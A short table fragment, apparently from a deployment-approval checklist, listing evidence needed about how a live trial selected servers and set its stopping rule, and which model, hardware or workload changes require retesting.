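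| How did the live trial choose its servers? | The selection method, and the stopping rule with the date when operators set it |
| When must the team test again? | A list of changes to the model, hardware or workload that cancel the approval |
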